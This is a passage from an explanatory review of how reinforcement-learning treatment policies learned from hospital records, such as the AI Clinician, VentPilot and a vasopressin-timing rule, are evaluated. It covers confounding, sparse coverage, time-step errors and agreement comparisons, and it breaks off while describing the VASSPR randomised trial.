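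A popular informal check failed too. It plots the death rate against the gap between the dose each patient got and the dose the policy recommends. If deaths are lowest where the gap is zero, the policy looks good. But Gottesman and colleagues found this U-shaped pattern even for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so patients who get little or no drug have the best outcomes whatever the policy recommends.

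A larger dataset doesn't necessarily make an estimate more reliable. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examines policies for preventing blood clots in stroke patients. One evaluation used 44,894 patients but had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that the paper cites as a common minimum. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The paper also treats disagreement between estimators as a warning sign. Fitted Q evaluation and a doubly robust method with capped weights differed by 0.055, well above the paper's limit of 0.02. With a reward adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007.

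### A sepsis policy built for evaluation

Some recent policies have explicit action probabilities, so analysts can calculate the weights. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians and assign a probability to each of the 25 treatment combinations. Their system draws eight candidates from this distribution. A separate network then picks the one with the highest estimated value, favouring candidates on which its two estimates agree. If the treatment the network ranks highest has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each draw, the system chooses it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. The system never chooses a treatment to which the language model assigns zero probability.

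On 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above the clinicians, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The FQE estimate was also higher for the policy. However, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The interval does not account for error in the fitted models, and both estimates use the same FQE predictions, so the FQE result adds little support. A version without the preference for agreement scored 1.02, above the highest possible value.

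Even a network trained only to copy clinicians had an effective sample size of about 2.5, because small differences from the estimated behaviour policy multiply over a patient's stay.

For 571 patients at a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the local clinicians' estimated behaviour until the records were sufficient to evaluate it. Among other conditions, they required an effective sample size of at least ten patients on validation data at every step. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The Beijing patients had a much higher death rate, and the policy there chose only vasopressor doses, so the mixing may not fully explain why this result differs from the first.

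### Details lost before evaluation

Hospitals and companies often simplify records before releasing them, which can make it impossible to evaluate a policy from the released data. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that, for single decisions, a release supports an evaluation if and only if all the patient histories merged into the same released record have the same weights for that evaluation.

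Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a drug, and a new policy would give it only to patients whose blood lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, is above 4. The hospital releases only whether lactate was above 2. An estimate of the new policy's safety should give treated patients with a level of 5 a weight of 2 and those with a level of 3 a weight of 0, but the released data don't distinguish them. More records in the same format would not help. One more column showing whether lactate was above 4 would be enough to assign the weights, even if the release omitted everything else about the patients' histories.

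Whether the condition holds depends on the question as well as the data. If two policies treat everyone with lactate above 2 the same way and differ only for other patients, the released data may be enough to compare the policies but not to evaluate either one on its own.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on 24 video-recommendation tasks from a dataset with nearly complete viewer responses. Splitting each released record into up to 64 groups according to what the policies would do narrowed the range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93 per cent, compared with 26 to 30 per cent when they split at random or by general user features. They also used an exercise app's records to test whether a user had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. Grouping the step counts into five-minute blocks left 6 to 7 per cent of cases unresolved, and adding the 40-minute total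 resolved them all.

### Checking how a policy responds

Analysts can also change one measurement in a patient's record and check whether the recommended treatment changes sensibly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) audited two sepsis policies this way. The first imitated doctors, and its inputs included their earlier treatment choices. The second used only the patient's condition as input and was trained with CQL and extra weight on unusual actions.

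The first policy looked better by standard measures. Its average squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the second, and its FQE score was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4). Ren and Liao then ran three audits:

- They added random noise to creatinine, a kidney measurement that they considered unimportant for these decisions. The first policy's doses changed about twice as much as the second's.
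- They raised lactate through 15 levels and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises. The second policy increased treatment by about 10 per cent, while the first cut it by about 15 per cent at moderate to high levels.
- They lowered blood pressure, first alone and then together with a faster heartbeat and rising lactate. The second policy responded more strongly to the combination, but the first barely distinguished the two cases.

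Ren and Liao call the first policy's behaviour "toxic mimicry". Doctors often withdraw vasopressors when they move a dying patient to comfort care, but these decisions aren't labelled in the records. A policy that copies the pattern may reduce treatment for a very sick patient who could still recover. Neither the imitation error nor the FQE score revealed this problem.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because without comfort-care labels nobody could remove those cases and retrain the policy. The two policies also differed in several ways, and all the data came from one Boston hospital. The second and third audits used only the best training run of each policy. Lactate rarely changes alone in real patients, so some test cases may be unrealistic. Ren and Liao treat the audits as a safety screen, because a policy can pass them all and still fail to improve survival.

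### Restricting a policy to what the records can check

One safeguard is a *high-confidence improvement test*, in which the hospital adopts a policy only if the lower confidence limit on its estimated performance is above the performance of current care. Suppose 79 per cent of patients currently survive and 115 equally weighted records match the new policy. At the 5 per cent level, the policy passes only if at least 99 of those 115 patients, or 86 per cent, survived. A policy that truly raised survival to 82 per cent would pass only about 15 per cent of the time. With 25 matching records, at least 24 patients must have survived.

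The test also becomes unreliable if a team keeps trying new policies until one passes. With 20 independent tests of policies that are no better than current care, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A team can avoid this by saving some records for a single final test.

More precise estimators allow more good policies to pass a safety check, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this use of its method. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez start earlier, with the choice of reward function. They look for reward functions that lead to policies close to past performance, which can be evaluated with high confidence from the available records.

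SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, restricts individual actions. Engineers set a minimum count. If an action has fewer examples than that in a given state, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the behaviour policy did. The new policy can shift probability only among the other actions. Suppose 1,000 patients in the same state received one of three doses, and the minimum count is 50:

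| Dose | Patients | Survived | Doctors' probability | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 610 | 80% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Medium | 350 | 84% | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| High | 40 | 95% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A policy chosen from these figures alone would give everyone the high dose, based on 40 patients. SPIBB instead moves patients from the low dose to the medium one, which raises estimated survival by 2.4 percentage points. This gain would be the same even if the 40 patients did well by chance, because SPIBB's policy uses the high dose as often as the baseline policy does.

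The evidence for SPIBB comes mainly from proofs and simulated tasks. Its guarantee applies when the same states recur often enough to count, so engineers using it in a hospital must first decide which patients are alike. SPIBB also does not protect against confounding, so it would withhold the drug in the earlier example. The mixing in Beijing is a related restriction that was tested on hospital data, but it limits how much probabilities can change and does not count examples.

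### Leaving some choices to people

A policy can offer doctors a set of actions whose estimated values are all close to the best, rather than recommend only one. This makes more of the old records usable. If doctors' past choices fell within the set 95 per cent of the time, about 3,585 of 10,000 records would match the policy for all 20 decisions, compared with 115 for a single action chosen 80 per cent of the time. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that allow more than one action. The safety estimate assumes that doctors would choose within the set as they did before. The set can also include an action whose value is badly overestimated.

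A policy can also hand unfamiliar cases to a person, such as a doctor. The doctor acts as before at those steps, so the ratio of new to old action probabilities is 1 and the record loses no weight. If the policy makes only 5 of 20 decisions and doctors chose the same action half the time on those 5, about 313 of 10,000 records match it on all five, instead of almost none. But the policy must detect unfamiliar cases, which is difficult when the recorded features omit what makes them unusual. The person also needs time to respond, and a car moving at 24 m/s travels 48 metres during a two-second handover.

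Human judgement may not correct bad advice reliably either. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians six written cases with AI information presented in one of three designs. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice but did not become significantly better. They found it easier to adapt and improve poor advice when it was direct and offered fewer options, so a long list of acceptable treatments may help the statistician evaluating a policy more than the doctor using it. The experiment did not test handing over unfamiliar cases, and written cases lack the time pressure of a ward.

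### How much a cautious policy can improve

The main objection to these restrictions is that a policy so close to past practice can improve on it only a little. If it changes the treatment of 5 per cent of patients, it can save at most 5 more lives per 100 patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) accept this limit in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* and conclude that old records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

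The possible gain depends on how much past practice varied. In the SPIBB example, doctors were divided between two common doses, so choosing the better one helped many patients without any new treatment. If they had all followed one protocol, the records would have contained no better alternative.

A hospital could also make one small change, collect new records and use them to check the next change. Each round would need enough patients for a meaningful test, and some improvements can't be made in small steps. If an antibiotic works only at a high dose, a small increase from a low dose would show no benefit.

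## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

The best-known treatment policy learned from hospital records is the AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis in intensive care. Its developers estimated that it would do far better than doctors, and other researchers disputed this within months. The dispute concerns both the evaluation methods described in the previous section and the conversion of irregular hospital records into regular rows of states and actions, a step that can bias the data before training.

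### The AI Clinician

Many sepsis patients develop dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids, vasopressors or both, but nobody knows the best balance between them. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that Gottesman and colleagues also used. They built it from 80 per cent of these admissions, in five steps:

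1. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's record, from around the onset of sepsis, and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values. Each group became a state.
3. They divided the total fluid given in a step into five levels and the highest vasopressor dose into another five, which made 25 possible actions.
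4. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, and left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times.
5. They set the reward at +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

The team built 500 such models from different samples and groupings. They estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling on the remaining admissions, and chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, where the recorded outcome was death in hospital. The policy's median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. On average it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent.

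These values can be roughly converted into death rates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and about 14 steps per record, survival is worth about 87 and death about −87. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent of patients who actually died. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2 per cent, which would mean preventing about nine deaths in ten. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim that better dosing would do this. They wrote that even a small reduction would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed. The estimate probably reflects which patients happened to match the policy more than what the policy would achieve.

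It was also sensitive to how the team modelled the doctors' behaviour. Across 500 different models of the doctors, with the policy held fixed, the policy's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in only 66.4 per cent of cases.

### The critique and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper's figures, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 models. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

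In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues gave the same reason as Gottesman and colleagues had for a similar result: only untreated patients, who are healthier, count towards the estimate. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate does not have this problem, because the policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. That shows the policy had not simply learned to do nothing, but its estimate still depends on the patients who happened to receive the recommended doses. The team assumed that the policy would take its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1 per cent. If that 1 per cent is spread evenly, and doctors were as likely to choose the recommended action as the one they gave, a single departure from the recommendation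 cuts a patient's weight in the estimate by a factor of about 2,400.

Jeter and colleagues also suggested that training had produced a policy that acted differently from doctors in hard cases, which would keep those deaths from lowering its estimated value. This is only partly right, because the policy was learned from the table of transitions, which includes the patients who died. The team used importance sampling later, to choose among the 500 candidates, and that choice could have favoured a policy that matched doctors' decisions in less ill patients.

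Jeter and colleagues built their own version of such a policy, using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was often below the usual target of 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the model and the group of patients were different from theirs, and that this was a single example. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressors, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. The example is therefore weak evidence about the original policy. But if the doctors did have an unrecorded reason, it is a hidden confounder, and the original training data may contain similar cases.

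The reply also reports that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had taken it at most 5 per cent of the time. The training data contained about 260 four-hour steps per state on average, so 5 per cent is about 13 examples. If a fifth of such patients died, the standard error of a death rate based on 13 of them would be about 11 percentage points. Choosing the action with the best recorded results from several this rare will often mean choosing one whose patients did well by chance.

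To show that the table of transitions was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million patients. The simulated death rate was 22.47 per cent, and the real one was 22.5 per cent. However, the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment. A table built from records of that treatment should reproduce its average death rate, even if the table is badly wrong about treatments that doctors seldom chose.

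The two groups agreed that nobody should yet use the AI Clinician on patients. Its developers called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Some of them later co-wrote *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the system. Such an assessment can examine dangerous recommendations directly, whereas an average return combines their effects with those of all the others.

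### Exclusions and time stamps

Preparing hospital records involves many small decisions, some of which introduce bias. For example, the AI Clinician's developers wanted to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped trying to save them. This was sensible, since a policy might otherwise copy the withdrawal of treatment, a problem Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry. The records did not clearly label these patients, so the team excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer receiving them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours.

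This rule uses the outcome to decide which records to keep. Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 100 patients just before data collection ends. Twenty are receiving comfort care and die that day, five die because their doctors stopped too early, and 75 recover. The rule removes all 25 deaths, so stopping vasopressors appears completely safe, although it killed five of the 80 patients whom doctors were still trying to save.

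Time stamps can also give a policy information that doctors lacked. MIMIC-III records a laboratory result at the time staff took the sample, although the result might reach the doctor much later. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their system therefore used some results before doctors had them. These results would not be available in time if the policy were used at the bedside.

### Treatments paired with the wrong state

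Dividing a record into steps creates a similar problem if researchers pair each treatment with measurements from the same step. For example, a doctor might see low blood pressure at hour 8, start a vasopressor, and stop it at hour 12 after the pressure recovers.

| Hours | Average blood pressure (mmHg) | Vasopressor | State if paired with the same step | State if paired with the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
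| 0–4 | 75 | none | 75 | no earlier data |
| 4–8 | 56 | none | 56 | 75 |
| 8–12 | 74 | high dose | 74 | 56 |
| 12–16 | 77 | none | 77 | 74 |

With same-step pairing, the data appear to show a patient with a pressure of 56 who gets no drug, recovers to 74, and then gets a high dose at a normal pressure. An algorithm trained on these data could learn that low pressure corrects itself and that vasopressors should go to patients whose pressure is already normal. The figure of 74 includes measurements taken after the drug began to work, so it would not be available when the decision is made at hour 8. Testing the policy on other records prepared the same way would not expose the error, because those records also include later measurements.

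*Off by a Beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) is about this kind of indexing error. Sun and Tang avoid it in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) by pairing a summary of the measurements from one step with the treatment in the next. Jeter and colleagues had raised a similar concern about the AI Clinician. They pointed out that blood pressure can collapse, prompt treatment and recover within four hours, so the record shows a patient with normal pressure receiving vasopressors.

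Correct pairing does not help when the cause and the response occur in the same time step. If the pressure in the example had dropped at 9:00 and the doctor had responded at 9:15, the dose would be paired with the normal pressure of hours 4 to 8. The drop would appear in the next state, as if the drug had caused it.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how often this happens among 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The records contained 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which they reduced or stopped it after a low one, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Dividing the records into time steps reversed the apparent order of the reading and the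 response in more than 70 per cent of these cases, even though the researchers took each state from the preceding step.

The figure is so high because the delays are short. If steps begin at arbitrary times, a reading and a response 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour step about 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour step about 94 per cent of the time. Averaging also hides dangerous readings. Glucose readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L average 6, which is normal, even though a reading of 3 is hypoglycaemic.

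### One, two, four or eight hours

Most sepsis studies have followed the AI Clinician in using four-hour steps. Its developers agreed in 2019 that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise between the amount of data available and the ability to follow rapid changes. Sun and Tang trained policies with one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps on the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays. They used BCQ, which restricts a policy to actions that doctors plausibly took.

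Policies with different step lengths are normally tested on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Sun and Tang therefore tested every policy on records prepared with each of the four step lengths. For instance, they tested a four-hour policy on one-hour records by repeating each of its actions four times. The table gives the survival rates, in per cent, they estimated by weighted importance sampling. The doctors' rate was 94.1 per cent.

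| Policy's step | One-hour records | Two-hour records | Four-hour records | Eight-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| **Effective sample size** | 26–50 | 45–81 | 144–163 | 306–341 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one- and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall, but the evidence that any of the policies would save lives is weak. Only one of the 16 confidence intervals underlying the table lies entirely above the doctors' rate of 94.09 per cent, and its lower bound is 94.12. The highest estimate, 97.6 per cent, comes from the smallest effective sample.

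The results also depended on how the team modelled the doctors' choices. The policies in the table used a fixed model, which estimated a doctor's likely choices from data on similar patients. When a neural network instead learned the doctors' behaviour alongside the policy, the effective sample size fell below the team's thresholds in 9 of 16 cases, and short steps no longer had a consistent advantage.

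Dividing hospital records into shorter time steps describes treatment more accurately but makes a learned policy harder to evaluate. A patient's record contains eight times as many decisions with one-hour steps as with eight-hour steps, so fewer records match the policy at every decision. A hospital that models care more realistically may therefore have less evidence about whether the resulting policy is safe.

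### Keeping the original timing

Sun and Tang's test records were also divided into regular steps, so they could not be used to test how a policy performs when treatment decisions come at irregular times. Frost and colleagues examined this with a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept in place of some animal studies. They used 30 virtual patients and set the time between insulin decisions at random, from ten minutes to two hours. They generated the training data with a program that had learned by trial and error to act as a competent but imperfect clinician.

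The team prepared several versions of this data. One kept the original decision times. Another treated every ten-minute interval as a new decision, even when the clinician had not changed the dose. Others averaged the data over two or four hours. The team trained behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL on each version, with 50 runs for each combination, and tested the policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

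IQL and CQL did best with the original timing and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour steps, all three methods did worse than the clinician, and their performance was up to 60 per cent lower than with the original timing. When cloning learned from the averaged data, nearly every episode ended early because the patient's glucose reached an extreme level.

An evaluation based on the averaged records would have missed this, because fitted Q-evaluation on those records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate when the records kept their original timing. A hospital that averaged its records and then evaluated a policy on them could therefore start a clinical trial of a policy worse than its existing care.

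Existing methods need only a small change to use irregular decision times. If Δ*t* is the number of ten-minute intervals until the next decision, the learning target becomes

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where *r* is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the next state counts for 99 per cent after a ten-minute wait and 89 per cent after two hours. The learner can then take into account how long it may have to wait before changing a dose.

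Treating every ten minutes as a new decision avoids averaging, but the policy is then learned as if a dose could be corrected within ten minutes, when in practice the dose may continue for two hours. The policy did worse than expected even when it could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated, since a two-hour infusion had become twelve separate decisions, each of which could lead the patient into an unfamiliar state.

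The simulation may exaggerate the damage, because the simulated patients had few measurements to make up for the lost detail. Its decision times were also unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real staff respond quickly to a deteriorating patient and may leave a stable one alone for hours. The original timing of real decisions is therefore informative, but it may also reflect concerns that nobody wrote down.

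### Other hospitals and other patients

The AI Clinician's test on outside hospitals was unusually large, but the hospitals were not a random sample. Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of the 459 available intensive-care units because their records of fluids and vasopressors were incomplete. Even the usable data contained more than 10,000 free-text labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor, norepinephrine. Jeter and colleagues argued that exclusions on this scale cast doubt on the remaining data. Komorowski and colleagues replied that removing unreliable hospitals in advance was the soundest option and that a missing computer interface has little to do with how a patient responds to fluids. Both arguments have some merit. The exclusions need not have distorted the comparison, but the result provides little evidence about hospitals with poor records, which would also struggle to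 supply the measurements the policy needs.

A policy's estimated benefit can be smaller at a second hospital, as it was when Pei and colleagues evaluated a restricted version of their sepsis policy on records from Beijing. Patients can also differ greatly between studies of the same disease in the same database. In MIMIC-III, 18.9 per cent of the patients in the AI Clinician study died within 90 days. The death rate was 40 per cent in Jeter and colleagues' group and 5.9 per cent in that of Sun and Tang, who excluded stays shorter than eight hours and did not follow patients for 90 days. An improvement estimated in one of these groups may not apply to the others.

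A good average across all the patients in a study could also conceal poor advice for the sickest. About two-thirds of the AI Clinician's patients never received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues considered these patients irrelevant to a system for dosing vasopressors, and thought that including them rewarded the system for recommending none. The developers replied that patients who never received a vasopressor belong in the data because deciding when to start a drug is among the hardest decisions in medicine. Reporting results separately for patients with and without low blood pressure would have helped to settle the disagreement.

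### When a patient's care agrees with the policy

The AI Clinician's developers also offered evidence that is easier to understand than importance sampling. In the outside hospitals, death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference grew. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random, as described in the previous section.

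The graph also averaged each patient's differences over time, a weakness Komorowski and colleagues pointed out themselves. A patient who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended, and later a litre less, therefore appeared to have followed it perfectly.

The pattern also varied between databases. In Boston, patients who received about 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended died at nearly twice the rate of those who received the recommended amount, but in the outside hospitals such patients did no worse. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this partly to the small Boston test set of 3,417 patients and partly to uncertainty about whether restricting fluids is harmful. But if that is uncertain, the graph cannot confirm that the policy's advice on fluids is right.

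The same issue arose in October 2026 with VentPilot, a system for recommending ventilator settings. Researchers in South Korea and the United States trained it on the records of 3,002 adults and took account of specialists' preferences. They then compared patients by how closely their care had matched its recommendations, using weights to adjust for measured differences. Closer agreement was associated with 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, stresses in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that VentPilot had not guided anyone's treatment. Agreement may have been more common in patients who were easier to manage.

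Gaps of this size can arise even when the ventilator settings have no effect. Suppose that half of all patients are easy to take off a ventilator and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half average 8. Suppose also that doctors' choices agree with the policy for 80 per cent of the easy patients and 30 per cent of the difficult ones. Patients whose care agreed with the policy then average 16.7 ventilator-free days, and the rest average 10.7. If the records include a severity score that classifies 80 per cent of patients correctly, adjusting for it reduces the gap from 6 days to 4.3, all of which comes from differences between patients that the score misses. Nobody can tell from the VentPilot comparison how much of its 5.0-day and 3.1-day gaps arose in a similar way.

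The researchers also reported that VentPilot scored higher than the doctors on fitted Q-evaluation, a separate calculation that hidden confounders can also distort. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the 2026 study of stroke patients discussed in the previous section, concluded that the apparent gains of its policies came from confounding.

Agreement comparisons can still show how often doctors already do what a policy recommends and in which patients they do something else. If patients whose care agreed with the policy did worse than similar patients, that would be a reason to look for dangerous advice before going further. But the doctors made these decisions without the policy, so the comparisons cannot show what happens when its advice changes a doctor's mind. Bihorac thinks a study of VentPilot should now answer that question. Of 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in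 healthcare that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three tested their policies prospectively in people, while 45 relied entirely on historical records.

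## Tests of learned recommendations on new patients

Doctors usually treat the low blood pressure of septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine. If that is not enough, international guidelines suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, but they don't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. One team learned a rule for when to add vasopressin from hospital records and published it in 2025. Another team ran a randomised trial of early against later vasopressin and published the results in 2026. Hospitals had begun enrolling patients in the trial a year before the rule was published, so the trial was not designed to test the rule, but its results do show how well a conclusion drawn from records held up in new patients.

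### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained their rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They used up to 120 hours of each patient's record, divided into one-hour steps. The only choice at each step was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate and SOFA, a score of organ failure.

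The team then applied the rule to 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals and compared its recommendations with what doctors had done. Norepinephrine doses here and below are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. All figures except those in the first row are medians.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
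| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule and clinicians differ by only an hour in the median timing of vasopressin. The larger difference is that the rule recommends it for many patients who never received it.

The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 higher than the doctors' (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). Among 628 held-out patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 (−48 to 129). The team also compared deaths by whether care agreed with the rule in each hour, adjusting for measured differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 per cent of patients would otherwise die, that ratio corresponds to a death rate of about 35 per cent.

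The choice of reward may partly explain why the rule recommends vasopressin so often. The drug raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so giving it earns reward for these immediate effects even when it does not change the patient's survival. When Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weight on every part of the reward, the link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant.

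### Few patients received what the rule recommends

The gap between 87 and 31 per cent is a coverage problem. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the outside patients. Doctors gave it to 2,362 of them at some point, but only 338, fewer than 4 per cent of the 8,884, received it in the hour when the rule would have started it.

If doctors start vasopressin in 4 per cent of the situations where the rule would, importance sampling counts each of those patients about 25 times. These patients may also be unusual, because a doctor who adds vasopressin while the norepinephrine dose is low may have seen the patient deteriorating quickly, or may work in a unit that treats shock more aggressively.

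Counting agreement hour by hour uses many more records. But in many of the hours when the doctor's decision matched the rule, the decision was not to start vasopressin yet, so those hours contain no direct evidence about the effects of giving it early.

### Checks for hidden confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is

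$$E = RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here that gives a risk ratio of about 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, and an E-value of 1.46. This means a hidden factor could explain the result if it were associated with both agreement and death by risk ratios of 1.46 each. The same calculation for the upper end of the odds ratio's confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a hidden factor with associations of that size could make the result statistically insignificant.

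These are modest associations for intensive care. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Suppose that delayed control doubles the risk of death, and that it affected 40 per cent of patients whose care disagreed with the rule and 26 per cent of those whose care agreed. The death rate would then be 1.11 times as high in the first group (1.4 divided by 1.26), even if vasopressin made no difference.

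The team also ran two falsification tests, which look for associations that should not exist. In one, agreement did not predict whether patients died in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test could expose some errors in the handling of time, but it is a weak check for confounding by severity, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both odd and even hours.

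The other test replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one that started vasopressin two hours after shock began. Agreement with that rule was not associated with fewer deaths (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is more reassuring because it shows that agreement with an early-start rule does not automatically look beneficial. It also means the OVISS records contained no sign that starting vasopressin early in every patient saves lives.

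The main result was sensitive to other choices. The odds ratio at one group of hospitals was 0.87 when the team added hospital characteristics, with an interval that just included 1. It was 0.91 when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, and the interval again included 1. The association was not significant with two-hour steps. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects and call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

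Some coverage was less cautious. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* described earlier treatment as cutting the odds of death by 19 per cent, but it also quoted Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor, as saying that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### A different rule that also looked good

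Agreement with a very different rule can also look beneficial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 and to withhold it below that dose. At least half of the OVISS rule's starts come at norepinephrine doses below 0.25. Yet 30.6 per cent of patients whose care followed the protocol died, compared with 52.6 per cent of the others. After adjustment for measured severity, departing from the protocol was still associated with about 2.3 times the odds of death.

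The make-up of the two groups suggests why. The reported figures imply that 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never reached the threshold or received vasopressin. They counted as correctly treated largely because their shock was milder. Of the 57 patients whose care departed from the protocol, 38 had reached the threshold but did not receive the drug. de Nadal warns that confounding and the timing of treatment could explain the association.

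Both protocols could be right if they suit different hospitals. A simpler explanation, as with VentPilot, is that agreement was more common in patients who were easier to treat.

### The randomised trial

VASSPR took place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe a design that randomised hospitals instead of individual patients. A computer assigned each hospital one of two strategies for its first month, and the hospital then switched to the other strategy every month:

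- Under the lower-threshold strategy, nurses started vasopressin when a patient's other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 of norepinephrine.
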